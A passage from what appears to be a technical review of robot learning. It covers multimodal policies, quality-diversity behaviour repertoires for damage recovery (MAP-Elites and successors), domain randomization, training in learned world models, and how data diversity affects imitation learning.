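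Römer and colleagues compare two fine-tuned copies of a policy to tell whether it has several valid actions or doesn't know what to do. This works only if both copies have learned the same routes, so it could fail when policies lose modes. Zhang and colleagues found that separately trained policies settled on different directions. If one copy always goes left and the other always goes right, they disagree completely, even though both routes are safe. Römer and colleagues start both copies from the same pre-trained model, which may keep them on the same side, but an ensemble trained from scratch has no shared starting point.

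Software can also check whether the samples form separate groups, which is roughly what FIPER's bins do. Two tight groups suggest two well-learned options, whereas a poor fit like the sin(1/*x*) example is more likely to fill the range between them. But grouping can't detect the controller problem, where both groups may be tight and one of them is wrong. Detecting that requires extra information, such as a prediction of each action's outcome.

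Datres and colleagues' mode counts could provide another check. If the demonstrations near a state contain two modes and the policy's samples fall into them, the scatter probably reflects a choice between the two. Samples that fall outside both modes would be more worrying. However, Datres and colleagues used their method to study datasets, not to monitor a running policy.

A narrow spread can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues ran their exact Push-T calculation on 256 noise samples, and the results matched 174 different demonstrated actions covering both directions. The ordinary trained policies matched fewer than three on average. Their samples had little scatter even though the scene had more than one good action. Restoring the lost mode would increase the scatter without making the robot less competent, so engineers would have to reset the threshold of any alarm based on spread.

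### What a spare mode is worth when the route is blocked

An alternative route helps only if the robot notices that its usual one has failed and then tries the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that lost modes matter for this reason, but they tested every task with all options available.

If a stuck robot draws new actions from the same policy, how soon it escapes depends on the probability of a mode that avoids the blockage. A mode with a 35% share comes up after about three independent draws on average, and one with a 2.4% share after about 42. A policy that has lost that mode completely could keep drawing the same blocked route indefinitely.

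Li, Krohn and colleagues tested the blocked-route case in *Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient* (2024). A simulated four-legged "ant" robot learned to reach goals in mazes by trial and error. Their method groups the successful paths into modes and trains a separate estimate of future reward for each mode, so that the best path doesn't displace the others. It also labels each mode so that a planner can choose between them.

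After training, they put random obstacles in the maze. If the ant stayed in one place for 10 steps, the planner switched it to a different mode. The ant reached the goal in every trial. Of the six other methods, the best two succeeded half the time and the rest between 0% and 45% of the time. These methods had generally learned one route, and the ant tended to stay stuck in front of an obstacle until time ran out.

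This is direct evidence that spare modes can help, but the ant with several modes was also the only one with a planner that detected when it was stuck. A fairer test would give every policy the same rule for detecting a blockage and let single-route policies back up and try again with some random variation. That would show how much of the gain came from the stored alternatives.

In one open maze with several routes to each goal, the ant with several modes took 143 steps on average, compared with 83 for TD3, a standard method that learned one route. Both almost always succeeded. Training the ant with several modes took about five times as long as training with TD3. If obstacles appeared in only 1% of runs, raising success in those runs from 50% to 100% would add half a percentage point to overall success. Because the modes are labeled, the robot could avoid most of the extra steps by using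 its fastest mode until something blocks it, but training would still take longer.

In *Dual-Force*, Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius (2025) train a set of policies for a simulated four-legged robot from recorded data instead of trial and error. Their method keeps each policy close to the states an expert visited and pushes policies apart if they behave too much alike. They report that the resulting variety made the simulated robot more robust when they changed the obstacles in its way.

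Stored modes also don't help if every route the robot has learned is blocked. In *Ergodic Imitation for Adaptive Exploration around Demonstrations* (2026), an agent that stops making progress searches an ever wider area around the demonstrated path. The paper reports that in a two-dimensional simulation with gaps in walls, the agent always found a way through eventually when the gaps were moved to 50 new positions. It states that policies which retrieve or generate learned paths would never succeed there, but gives no measurements of them. Unlike the simulated point, a real arm may knock things over as it feels its way around an obstacle, so a second route that it has already practised would be safer if one is open.

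## Repertoires of behaviour for damage and surprise

A robot with a broken leg needs another way of walking, since a second route past an obstacle is little use if it can't walk as usual. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a robot thousands of gaits in advance and had it try a few after something broke. Gaits that use the legs differently don't all depend on the same leg, so some of them should still work. If engineers instead wrote a backup gait for each kind of damage, they would have to foresee the damage, and the robot would need sensors to diagnose it.

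### How MAP-Elites fills its cells

An ordinary optimiser looks for the single best behaviour. A quality-diversity algorithm collects many different behaviours and keeps the best example it finds of each kind. The standard one, MAP-Elites, which Cully and colleagues introduced, works as follows:

1. Engineers choose a few features that describe a behaviour and divide the range of each into intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
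2. The software generates some random behaviours, simulates them and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
3. It picks a stored behaviour at random, makes a slightly altered copy and simulates the copy.
4. If the copy belongs in an empty cell, or performs better than the behaviour already there, the software stores it. Otherwise it discards the copy. It then returns to step 3.

Suppose MAP-Elites sorts a walking robot's gaits by two features, the share of time its left feet touch the ground and the share of time its right feet do. Dividing each feature into five intervals gives 25 cells. One cell holds an even trot with a speed of 0.30 metres per second. An altered copy of the trot is a limp that relies on the left feet and reaches only 0.12 metres per second. An ordinary optimiser would discard the limp because it is slower, but MAP-Elites keeps it because its cell is empty. Later,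 a limp that reaches 0.18 metres per second replaces it in that cell. If a right leg breaks, this limp may be the fastest gait that still works.

Altering stored behaviours works well because a good gait of one kind can often be turned into a good gait of another with a small change. In a simulation with 20 million trials, MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 cells with gaits averaging 0.22 metres per second, while random generation filled about 8,600 with gaits averaging 0.06.

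### Choosing the next gait to try

The robot in the main experiment had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers specified each gait. The features were the share of time each leg touched the ground, in steps of 25 percentage points, which gave 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated trials, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits. The simulated robot was undamaged and walked on flat ground.

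After damage, many of the simulated speeds are wrong. The robot corrects them with a Gaussian process, a model that gives every gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty, and assumes that similar gaits have similar errors. Write *P*(*x*) for the simulated speed of gait *x*, and *k* for the similarity of two gaits, which is 1 if their features are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. Ignoring a small allowance for measurement noise, one test of gait *χ* changes the prediction for every other gait to

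μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, χ) · [ measured speed of χ − P(χ) ]

and its uncertainty to

σ(x) = √( 1 − k(x, χ)² )

The robot next tries the gait with the highest *μ*(*x*) + *κσ*(*x*), where *κ* sets how much it favours uncertain gaits. The table shows an invented example that uses the paper's similarity formula and its *κ* of 0.05. Gait B differs from A by 25 percentage points in the use of one leg, and C differs from A by 50 points in four legs. The robot tries A first because A has the highest simulated speed, but A reaches only 0.04 metres per second.

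| Gait | Simulated speed | Similarity to A | New prediction | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

A single failure makes the robot skip B and its neighbours and try something quite different. This depends on both uncertainty and diversity, because the model is useful only if the map contains a behaviour like C. The uncertainty bonus changes the choice only when the predictions are close. For example, a gait predicted at 0.20 with an uncertainty of 0.66 scores 0.233, and ranks below an unfamiliar one predicted at 0.19, which scores 0.24. Cully and colleagues chose a low *κ* because they had already done most of the exploration in simulation.

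The value of *σ* for a gait depends on how close the robot's tests have come to that gait, not on the speeds measured in them, so a series of surprising failures doesn't increase the model's uncertainty about the rest of the map.

The search stops when the robot has found a gait that reaches at least 90% of the highest speed predicted for any gait, or after 20 trials. It reached the 20-trial limit in only 2 of 240 runs on the physical robot.

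### What the six-legged robot recovered

Cully and colleagues ran the search 40 times in each condition, using eight separately built maps. The table shows the median speed, in metres per second, of the gaits the search found and of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
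| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four unrepaired kinds of damage, recovery took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. The slowest cases took about 16 trials and a little over two minutes.

The hand-designed gait is a weak comparison because it can't adapt. A better test, done in simulation, removed each leg in turn and tried the method with parts left out. The table gives median speeds.

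| Method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choice from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Guided search of the map, without simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Guided search without a map | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Most of the benefit came from having the map, since even gaits chosen from it at random worked well. Uncertainty-guided search increased speed by about a quarter, but only when it started from the simulated speeds. The test doesn't fully separate the effects of diversity and quality, because the map contains gaits that are both varied and good. Separating them would require a comparison with thousands of fast gaits that all resemble one another.

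### From walking straight to crossing a maze

Crossing a room takes many skills, such as turning and walking sideways, and a damaged robot needs several ways to do each. A single map covering every combination becomes enormous. *Hierarchical Quality-Diversity for Online Damage Recovery* (Allard, Smith and colleagues, 2022) splits the problem into three layers. The bottom layer stores one-second movements of a single leg. The middle layer combines six of these into one second of walking, and the top layer chains three of these one-second walks together.

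The middle layer also records which legs touch the ground more than 30% of the time, which gives 2⁶ = 64 patterns. A planner chooses where to go next, and a Gaussian process chooses which pattern of legs to use. The top layer needed only about 3,000 entries. A single-layer map with the same features held about 72,500 entries, which led to only about 2,500 distinct destinations.

The first tests were in simulation. A six-legged robot had to cross a maze with one leg stuck in the air, or with both middle legs stuck. The layered method took a median of 24 actions, compared with 28 for the best of three earlier methods based on repertoires. In the harder runs (the 75th percentile), it took 32 actions, which was 20% fewer than that method (40) and about 18% fewer than the best alternative in those runs, another of the earlier methods (39).

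Allard and colleagues also report 57% fewer complete failures (runs that didn't finish within 80 actions) than the method that took 28 actions, which failed more often than the other two. The exact figure is doubtful, because the extended paper, *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity*, gives 78% for what appears to be the same experiment.

The extended paper adds a physical robot with its right middle leg removed, in a similar maze. Each method made 16 runs.

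| Method | Median actions, physical robot |
|---|---|
| Layered repertoire, guided choice of legs | 26 |
| Layered repertoire, random choice of legs | 32 |
| Single-layer map that includes leg use | 46 |
| Single-layer map of destinations only | 53 |

The layered repertoire took 43% fewer actions than the better single-layer map. As in the experiment by Cully and colleagues, much of the gain came from having alternatives. The difference between guided and random choice was statistically significant in simulation (23 actions compared with 25) but not on the physical robot.

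Luck in training also mattered. The robot needed only 28 actions with one of the four destination-only maps, probably because that map happened to contain many gaits that didn't use the missing leg. It needed more than 50 with each of the other three. The robot also had more help than it would get in a collapsed building, since it knew where the walls were and an external camera system tracked its position.

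Knowing which leg is broken would also help. In simulation, a version of the layered method that started with this information took 19 actions instead of 24. Trial and error avoids the need for diagnosis, but a robot with cheap, reliable fault sensors should use them.

### Learned features and near-optimal policies

Hand-chosen features limit the kinds of variety a search can find. The exact choice of features mattered little for the six-legged robot, which recovered about as well in simulation with six features drawn at random from a list of 63. But a person still had to write that list, and Allard and colleagues name the need for such expertise as one of their method's main limitations.

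Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, derive the features from what each policy does. Their method records the combinations of state *s* and action *a* that occur during a policy's rollouts. It passes each combination through many random wave functions,

φᵢ(s, a) = √(2/D) · cos( wᵢ · [s; a] + bᵢ )

where *D* is the number of functions and *wᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random constants. Averaging the results, with less weight on later moments, gives a list of *D* numbers for each policy. Two policies that visit the same states and actions equally often get almost the same list, and Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between lists approximates a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The method then finds the few directions in which good policies vary most, uses these as features for a quality-diversity search, and updates them as the collection grows.

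Several reinforcement-learning methods take a different approach and train a small set of policies that must all be nearly as good as the best one. In one common form, they maximise the differences between policies π₁ to πₙ subject to

J(πᵢ) ≥ α · J\*

where *J* is a policy's expected reward and *J\** is the best achievable. If *α* is 0.9 and reward equals speed, the limp at 0.18 metres per second in the earlier example would not qualify, because the trot reaches 0.30. The reasoning is that several excellent solutions are unlikely to share every weakness. SMERL, a well-known method of this type, rewards policies for being easy to tell apart as well as for doing the task.

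Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested both approaches on a simulated two-legged walker after changing its mass or the friction of the ground. Aurora and LSTM-Aurora also learn features, but from the states alone, and DvD-ES trains a group of policies together for performance and variety. The "effective number" is an estimate of how many distinct policies a collection contains. The other columns show the performance of each method's best policy, summed over a range of changes.

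| Method | Effective number | Changed mass | Changed friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 12.2 | 296 | 1,430 |
| LSTM-Aurora | 3.4 | 272 | 1,226 |
| Aurora | 2.9 | 261 | 1,309 |
| DvD-ES | 1.1 | 114 | 1,204 |
| SMERL | 5.5 | 71 | 496 |
| Quality-diversity with hand-chosen features | 1.6 | 13 | 30 |

AutoQD had the most variety and adapted best, but its lead over the next method was only about 9% for both kinds of change. Among the other methods, more variety didn't reliably mean better adaptation. DvD-ES effectively had a single policy and still coped well with changed friction, while SMERL had five times as many and did much worse. The comparison also favours large collections, because the scores don't count the trials a robot would need to find the best of thousands of policies.

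Learned features can pick up useless variety. On a simulated running task, AutoQD found many different ways of sliding slowly forward.

### Learning a repertoire on the robot itself

Near-optimal policies did better in a test reported in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025). The system, URSA, learned in five hours directly on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. It practised in both real rollouts and ones imagined by a world model trained on the robot's own experience. URSA stored 4,096 skills, described by two learned features, and searched them after damage using the method of Cully and colleagues.

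In simulation, URSA beat its rivals in five of nine damage scenarios, including failures of upper-leg joints. But when whole legs failed, it did worse than DOMiNiC, which had only eight policies, all close to optimal. Grillotti and colleagues suggest that because one network produces all of URSA's gaits, many of them rely on the same legs. If so, the repertoire contains far fewer real alternatives than its 4,096 entries.

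On the physical robot, URSA did best in three of five damage scenarios. In one run it recovered within eight trials. Each result is the median of only two runs, so the three-of-five count could easily change with more data, but the experiment shows that a robot can build a useful repertoire without a simulator.

Simulators are imperfect, but running all 40 million of the five-second gaits that Cully and colleagues simulated for their map would take more than six years on a real robot. Robots that are hard to simulate therefore need a much smaller search. In *Behavioral Repertoires for Soft Tensegrity Robots*, Doney, Petridou and colleagues (2020) ran MAP-Elites on a springy robot that moves by vibrating and has only three motor speeds to set. In 500 ten-second trials, MAP-Elites found 110 distinct behaviours, compared with 71 for random settings, but these filled only 13% of the map's cells.

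Transfer from simulation remains the more common approach for walking robots. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) reports that a physical four-legged robot successfully used a set of skills learned in simulation, although the method relies partly on expert knowledge.

### Damage outside the map and risky trials

A repertoire can't help if none of its behaviours suits the damage. Cully and colleagues observed this with an eight-joint robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Its repertoire held more than 11,000 arm postures, indexed only by gripper position. They tested the arm under 14 damage conditions with stuck or offset joints. In 12 of them, the arm reached the bin in every run. In the other two it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs, because the repertoire lacked the postures that would have worked.

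The choice of features partly explains this, because each cell stored one posture for one gripper position. The map therefore contained thousands of positions but only one way to reach each. Adding a feature such as the bend of the elbow would preserve alternatives but multiply the number of cells. The test involved only reaching and releasing, so it provides little evidence about whether a repertoire would help a damaged arm grasp or assemble things.

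Trying gaits after damage can also be dangerous. Some of the six-legged robot's trials could flip it over, and the method recorded these only as slow gaits. The rule for choosing the next gait accounts for speed and uncertainty but not for the consequences of a failed trial. That may be acceptable for a small robot in an empty laboratory, but a heavy humanoid that falls in a hospital corridor could injure somebody on its first trial.

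URSA has a safety limit that penalises states outside a hand-defined safe set, such as those where the robot is no longer upright. However, the robot learns to stay within this limit while its body is intact, and a gait that used to be stable may not be after a leg fails. A safer procedure would be to stop, move people away and test the least energetic gaits first. This would take longer than a minute, and not every robot can stop safely.

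### One policy that adjusts itself

A single policy might avoid these trials by adapting as it moves. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a walking policy that can control many kinds of robot. Earlier adaptive policies used only a few hundred milliseconds of recent experience. LocoFormer uses a history several orders of magnitude longer that includes earlier attempts, so a fall in one can change how the robot walks in the next. The paper reports that the policy adapts to locked or damaged limbs without having trained on them.

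*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) tests a similar idea on a physical four-legged robot. The robot's developers trained four expert policies, one for the intact robot and the others for the robot with one, two or all four limbs missing. They then trained a single network, the combined policy, to predict the experts' actions from recent sensor readings. The combined policy consistently moved the robot further forward than the original policy when one hind limb was cut at a random point, when both hind limbs were gone, and when only a single module was left. The two policies showed no statistically significant difference on the intact robot.

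These policies are serious alternatives to repertoires because they need no stored map or separate search. Robots using them may still fall while adapting, so the danger to people nearby remains. The only baseline for the four-legged robot's policy was a policy never trained for damage, which is as weak a comparison as the hand-designed gait in the 2015 experiment. A fair comparison would test a repertoire and an adaptive policy on the same robot, with the same simulated training time and the same unforeseen damage, and would measure both falls and recovery time.

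## Varied training data and simulated worlds

Cully and colleagues built their map of gaits in a single simulated world. Engineers can instead vary the simulator while a policy trains, a method called domain randomization. The software draws new values for properties such as friction, mass, lighting and delay, usually before each simulated attempt. If the policy learns to cope with all of these worlds, the real world may be no harder for it than another simulated one.

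Write *ξ* for one set of values, *p*(*ξ*) for the distribution they come from and *J*(*π*, *ξ*) for the reward that policy *π* earns in that simulated world. Training looks for the policy that does best on average:

maximise over π: E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)} [ J(π, ξ) ]

Engineers usually choose the ranges for simulation parameters by hand. *CTBC* (2025), a paper on a two-legged wheeled robot that climbs obstacles without cameras, varies the friction coefficient from 0.2 to 1.6, the added mass from −0.5 to 2 kilograms and the delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds.

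Training on randomized simulations has a good record. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a 2017 object detector that was trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. In 2019, OpenAI automatically widened the range of randomization as its policy improved, and the policy then manipulated a physical Rubik's Cube with a robot hand.

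### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose a robot has to slide a puck to a target at distance *d* and can't touch it again after releasing it. At release speed *v*, the puck stops after *v*²/(2*μg*), where *μ* is the friction coefficient and *g* is gravity. If the robot can't measure the friction and trains to minimise the average squared miss, the best speed satisfies

v² = 2gd · E[1/μ] / E[1/μ²]

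The table shows where the puck stops if the target is one metre away and the real friction is 0.5.

| Friction range in training | Puck stops at |
|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 99 cm |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 49 cm |
| 0.1 to 1.0 | 51 cm |

The policy trained on friction values from 0.2 to 0.3 does badly because that range excludes the real value. The policy trained on the widest range does almost as badly, even though that range includes it. A throw hard enough for a friction of 0.5 would send the puck five metres on the most slippery surface, so this policy learns to throw gently on every surface.

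Walking robots show the same pattern. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a humanoid. The robot's forward speed error was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with moderate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. The paper attributes the rise in error with wide ranges to overly cautious behaviour.

Caution can still help when conditions vary. *GzDRL* (2026) tested this with a simulated drone balancing a pole. Varying the drone's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% lowered its reward during training from 428 to 398. But on 1,000 new episodes with varied settings, the policy trained with variation scored 643, compared with 440 for one trained on fixed settings. Scores differed a lot between episodes, with standard deviations of about 200.

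Varying a setting doesn't always help. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), randomizing the strength of the motor controllers brought no clear benefit on the real robot. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the textbook advice to measure the important properties as accurately as practical and randomize what remains uncertain. It includes an example from 2018, in which a four-legged robot's policy transferred to the real machine only after its developers had also improved the simulated motors.

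Randomization also can't correct an error that every simulated world shares. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes an earlier system that gave a gripper's pads a friction coefficient of 100. Almost any grasp then worked in simulation, including physically implausible ones, and varying the objects' mass didn't expose the problem. Lowering the friction to 2 removed many of the implausible grasps. Policies trained from scratch with even lower friction failed to learn, so engineers may have to accept some unrealistic physics to get training started.

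### BayesSim: inferring the range from data

Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, replaced guessed ranges with a distribution inferred from recordings of the robot. By Bayes' rule, the probability of simulator settings *θ*, given a recorded movement *x*, is

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ)

where *p*(*θ*) is the original guess. The difficulty is that a simulator can produce a movement from given settings, but it usually can't calculate *p*(*x* | *θ*), the probability of a particular movement. BayesSim gets round this in four steps:

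1. The software draws many settings from the original guess and simulates the robot with each.
2. It summarises each movement in a few numbers, such as the average change in position and how strongly changes follow the robot's actions.
3. A model learns to predict, from such a summary, a distribution over the settings that produced it. The distribution is a mixture of bell curves, so it can have several peaks.
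4. The software enters the summary of the real movement, and the policy then trains in simulators drawn from the resulting distribution.

The diversity in training now comes from uncertainty about the simulator. If the recordings determine the friction precisely but not the mass, training varies the mass widely and the friction hardly at all. The distribution can also capture settings that depend on each other. When Ramos and colleagues inferred the length and mass of a pole balanced on a cart, a long, light pole and a short, heavy one both fit the data. Separate ranges for length and mass would also have included long, heavy poles.

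They then trained a simulated robot arm to move an object across a table, with friction between 0.1 and 1.0. When the arm could keep pushing the object and correct its mistakes, training on the full range worked very well. When it could push the object only once, as in the puck example, training on the full range worked poorly at every friction value, and training on the inferred distribution worked much better near the true value. An accurate range therefore matters less for a robot that can observe and correct its errors.

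The "real" recordings in these experiments came from the same simulators with the true settings hidden. This tests the inference, but not the harder case where the simulator lacks something the real robot has, such as a flexible joint. The method might then assign high probability to a wrong friction value that mimics the joint's effect. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) develops the same idea for recordings made before training. It notes that an existing guarantee for uniform ranges weakens rapidly as the number of candidate simulators grows, partly because uniform ranges don't use data from the real robot.

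### Ten thousand attempts on real robots

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test on physical robots. They trained VLAs entirely in simulation, then ran more than 10,000 real-world trials of two-armed tasks, changing the background, lighting, objects, clutter and positions. In training, they separately varied the background textures, irrelevant objects on the table, lighting, head camera position and table height.

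Varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying textures or lighting. A higher table changes the movement the robot has to make, while new wallpaper doesn't. VLAs also start from models trained on huge numbers of ordinary images, so they may already have learned to ignore wallpaper. A separate simulation study, cited by He and Xu, also found that camera position and the arrangement of objects were critical.

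Redrawing the settings at every simulated step worked better than redrawing them once per attempt. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the policy focusing more on the relevant objects. More realistic graphics and physics also helped, with diminishing returns. Variety and realism therefore complement each other, and an engineer with a crude simulator may gain more from improving it than from randomizing it further.

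### Worlds generated by a learned model

Building a simulated kitchen takes a lot of work, but a world model that predicts video needs only a photograph to start from. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA inside such a model, using GPT-4o to judge from the generated video whether each attempt succeeded. They then tested the policy on a real WidowX arm, with 50 attempts per task.

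| Task | Demonstrations only | Practice in an ordinary simulator | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The ordinary simulator had an advantage because it contained digital copies of the test scenes, whereas the world-model practice didn't include the test tasks. The two methods also used different rewards. The policy so rarely finished a task in the ordinary simulator that Sharma and colleagues had to give it credit for partial progress there. The table therefore compares two complete training methods, which differ in more than the quality of their simulated worlds.

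These results also provide little evidence about variety. Sharma and colleagues did test it by adding distracting objects to the starting images with an image editor, writing four new instructions, or including five more tasks. Success rose from 74% to between 78% and 81%. However, they measured this inside the world model, where a policy can score well by exploiting the model's mistakes. Practising from a single image of the test scene raised real-world success at closing the drawer from 62% to 100%, but generally made the policy worse at other tasks. Narrow training would therefore be better for a robot that only ever has to close one drawer.

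Later work confirms that practice in generated worlds can transfer to real robots. *WoVR+* (2026) reports an increase in average success on six real tasks from 39.2% to 55.8%. The accuracy of the worlds also matters a great deal, since varied worlds are of little use if they all get the physics wrong. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) describes a repair to a world model, learned from simulated examples of the results of different actions. Policies trained in the original and repaired models each made 200 real attempts, and the operator didn't know which policy was running. Success was 46.0% with the original model and 76.5% with the repaired one. In *GroundedDream* (2026), improving the alignment of a model's physics gave policies a 12-point advantage.

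### More places or more repetitions

For recorded demonstrations, the best-known result on variety comes from Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. People with handheld grippers recorded two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, in 32 places with a different object in each. Lin and colleagues trained diffusion policies on subsets of these recordings and tested them in eight new places with new objects. The shortfall from a perfect score of 1 roughly followed a power law,

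1 − score = β · X^α

where *X* is the number of combinations of place and object, and *α* is negative.

More demonstrations per place helped at first, but the benefit levelled off at about 50 per combination (400, 800 and 1,600 in total for 8, 16 and 32 combinations). In a related experiment that used one object in every place, adding places still helped when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. This supports the case for diverse training, because the improvement did not come from having more data.

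With 32 combinations and 50 demonstrations of each, success rates in new places ranged from 85% to 92.5% across four tasks. For the two additional tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, four people collected all the data in one afternoon. The power law is less certain because each curve has only six points. It predicts that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 combinations, but nobody has tested this. Each policy also learned only one task.

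### Equal amounts of data with different variety

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, asked whether the same holds for large-scale pre-training. They used AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million demonstrations by one type of robot in over 100 settings, and built three pre-training sets, each with a tenth of the data:

- The "few scenes" set came from a random tenth of the settings.
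- The "few tasks" set came from the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the later tests, in many settings.
- The "full variety" set had a random tenth of the demonstrations of every task.

After pre-training a VLA called GO-1 on each set, they fine-tuned every version on the same demonstrations of four tasks: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich. Each version made 120 attempts, ten per task in each of three conditions: a familiar scene, a scene with visual distractions, and one with new objects and surroundings. The score is the average credit for the steps of a task, so 0.5 doesn't mean half the attempts succeeded.

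| Pre-training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| 10%, few scenes | 0.33 |
| 10%, few tasks | 0.36 |
| 10%, full variety | 0.46 |
| 25%, full variety | 0.53 |
| All | 0.58 |

Pre-training with full variety improved the score by 0.18, more than twice as much as either restricted set. The comparison with the "few tasks" set is the more surprising one, because 71% of that set's demonstrations contained skills that the tests needed, compared with 59% in the varied set. He and Xu argue that variety helps when it matches the variation a robot will meet in use, and that their explanation would be weakened if irrelevant variety beat targeted data. This experiment comes close to such a case, although most of the varied set was relevant. It at least shows that people are poor judges of which data will be relevant.

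Shi and colleagues conclude that variety of scenes matters more than variety of skills. With new objects and surroundings, the fully varied set beat the "few scenes" set by 0.13 and the "few tasks" set by 0.08. However, the "few scenes" set is a random tenth of the settings and probably also contains fewer tasks, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of scene variety.

Once the data was varied, adding more of it still helped, but slowly. According to the fitted curve, doubling the pre-training data closes about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

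### Whether pre-training needs many robots

Many developers pool data from different robots because they expect a policy to need this variety to work on a new robot. Shi and colleagues tested this with another model, RDT. They pre-trained one version on Open X-Embodiment, which combines data from 22 types of robot, and another only on AgiBot World. They then fine-tuned both for robots that AgiBot World doesn't include.

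With 125 demonstrations per task on a simulated Franka arm, the multi-robot version did slightly better than the single-robot version. They did equally well with 250, and the single-robot version did better with more. On a real two-armed robot, the single-robot version averaged 0.43 over five tasks, compared with 0.38 for the multi-robot version. It scored higher on four of the tasks but clearly lower on folding shorts, at 0.48 versus 0.65.

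The pooled collection already included the kinds of robot used in the tests, which should have helped it. But the two collections also differ in size, cameras and quality of demonstrations. The experiment shows that good data from one robot can be enough, which is all Shi and colleagues claim, but not that variety of robots is useless in itself. Walking policies described by He and Xu did better on new robots as the number of simulated bodies in training grew to about a thousand.

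Pooling data can also do harm. He and Xu explain that if each part of a collection covers a narrow range of scenes, a policy may learn to recognise which part an image comes from instead of learning the task. They also cite work in which changing only the proportions of the Open X-Embodiment datasets improved results by more than 40% over equal weighting.

### When demonstrators move at different speeds

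The clearest evidence that more diverse data isn't always better comes from differences between the people who record the demonstrations. Policies usually output actions in chunks of a fixed length. If two people move a slice of bread to a plate along the same path, one twice as fast as the other, a chunk that takes the faster person to the plate takes the slower one only halfway. Both start from the same camera image, so the policy has two conflicting targets for that image, and nothing in it shows which one applies.

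Shi and colleagues removed this variation but kept differences of route, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. They trained a small network to predict, from the camera images, how far the robot typically moves in one chunk of actions. For each training example, the software then finds the number of recorded steps *L* whose total movement is closest to that prediction:

L = argmin over L of | predicted movement − movement in L steps |

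The software stretches or compresses those *L* steps to the standard length. For example, people might typically move the gripper 12 centimetres in a chunk of 30 actions. If a slow demonstrator takes 40 steps to cover that distance, the software compresses them into 30. Because the prediction depends on the scene, the robot can still slow down for delicate work, which a single fixed speed would prevent.

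With the varied tenth of AgiBot World, this correction raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, a 15% improvement that matches the score from 2.5 times as much pre-training data without the correction. Correcting only the pre-training data gave 0.49, and correcting only the fine-tuning data gave 0.50. The score for pouring water rose most, from 0.20 to 0.32. The standard errors of the two averages are 0.04 and 0.03, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but Shi and colleagues report that it is statistically significant. In a further test, the fully pre-trained model did better with 60 corrected demonstrations than with 120 uncorrected ones on both tasks tested.

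The correction needs a controller that can follow the altered speeds accurately. It doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill. It also leaves other bad habits in the data, such as pointless pauses.

### Which variety to collect

The helpful kinds of variety, such as new rooms, objects, camera positions and table heights, mostly change what the robot observes and often what it should do as a result. Differences in speed between demonstrators change the recorded actions but nothing the robot can observe, so the policy can only treat them as noise. An overly wide friction range causes a similar problem for a robot that gets only one throw, because the right speed depends on friction it can't detect. The same range can be useful for training if the robot can feel the friction as it pushes.

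Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible view in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of data sources. They warn that extra data brings little benefit when it is repetitive, badly labelled or poorly synchronised, and they list recordings of failure and recovery among the kinds that remain scarce. They also ran automatic checks on 10,208 hours of robot data and marked 135 hours for exclusion. The checks look for problems such as sudden jumps and impossible positions but do not compare demonstrators' speeds, so they would probably miss the variation that Shi and colleagues found harmful.

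### Fewer failures or better uncertainty estimates

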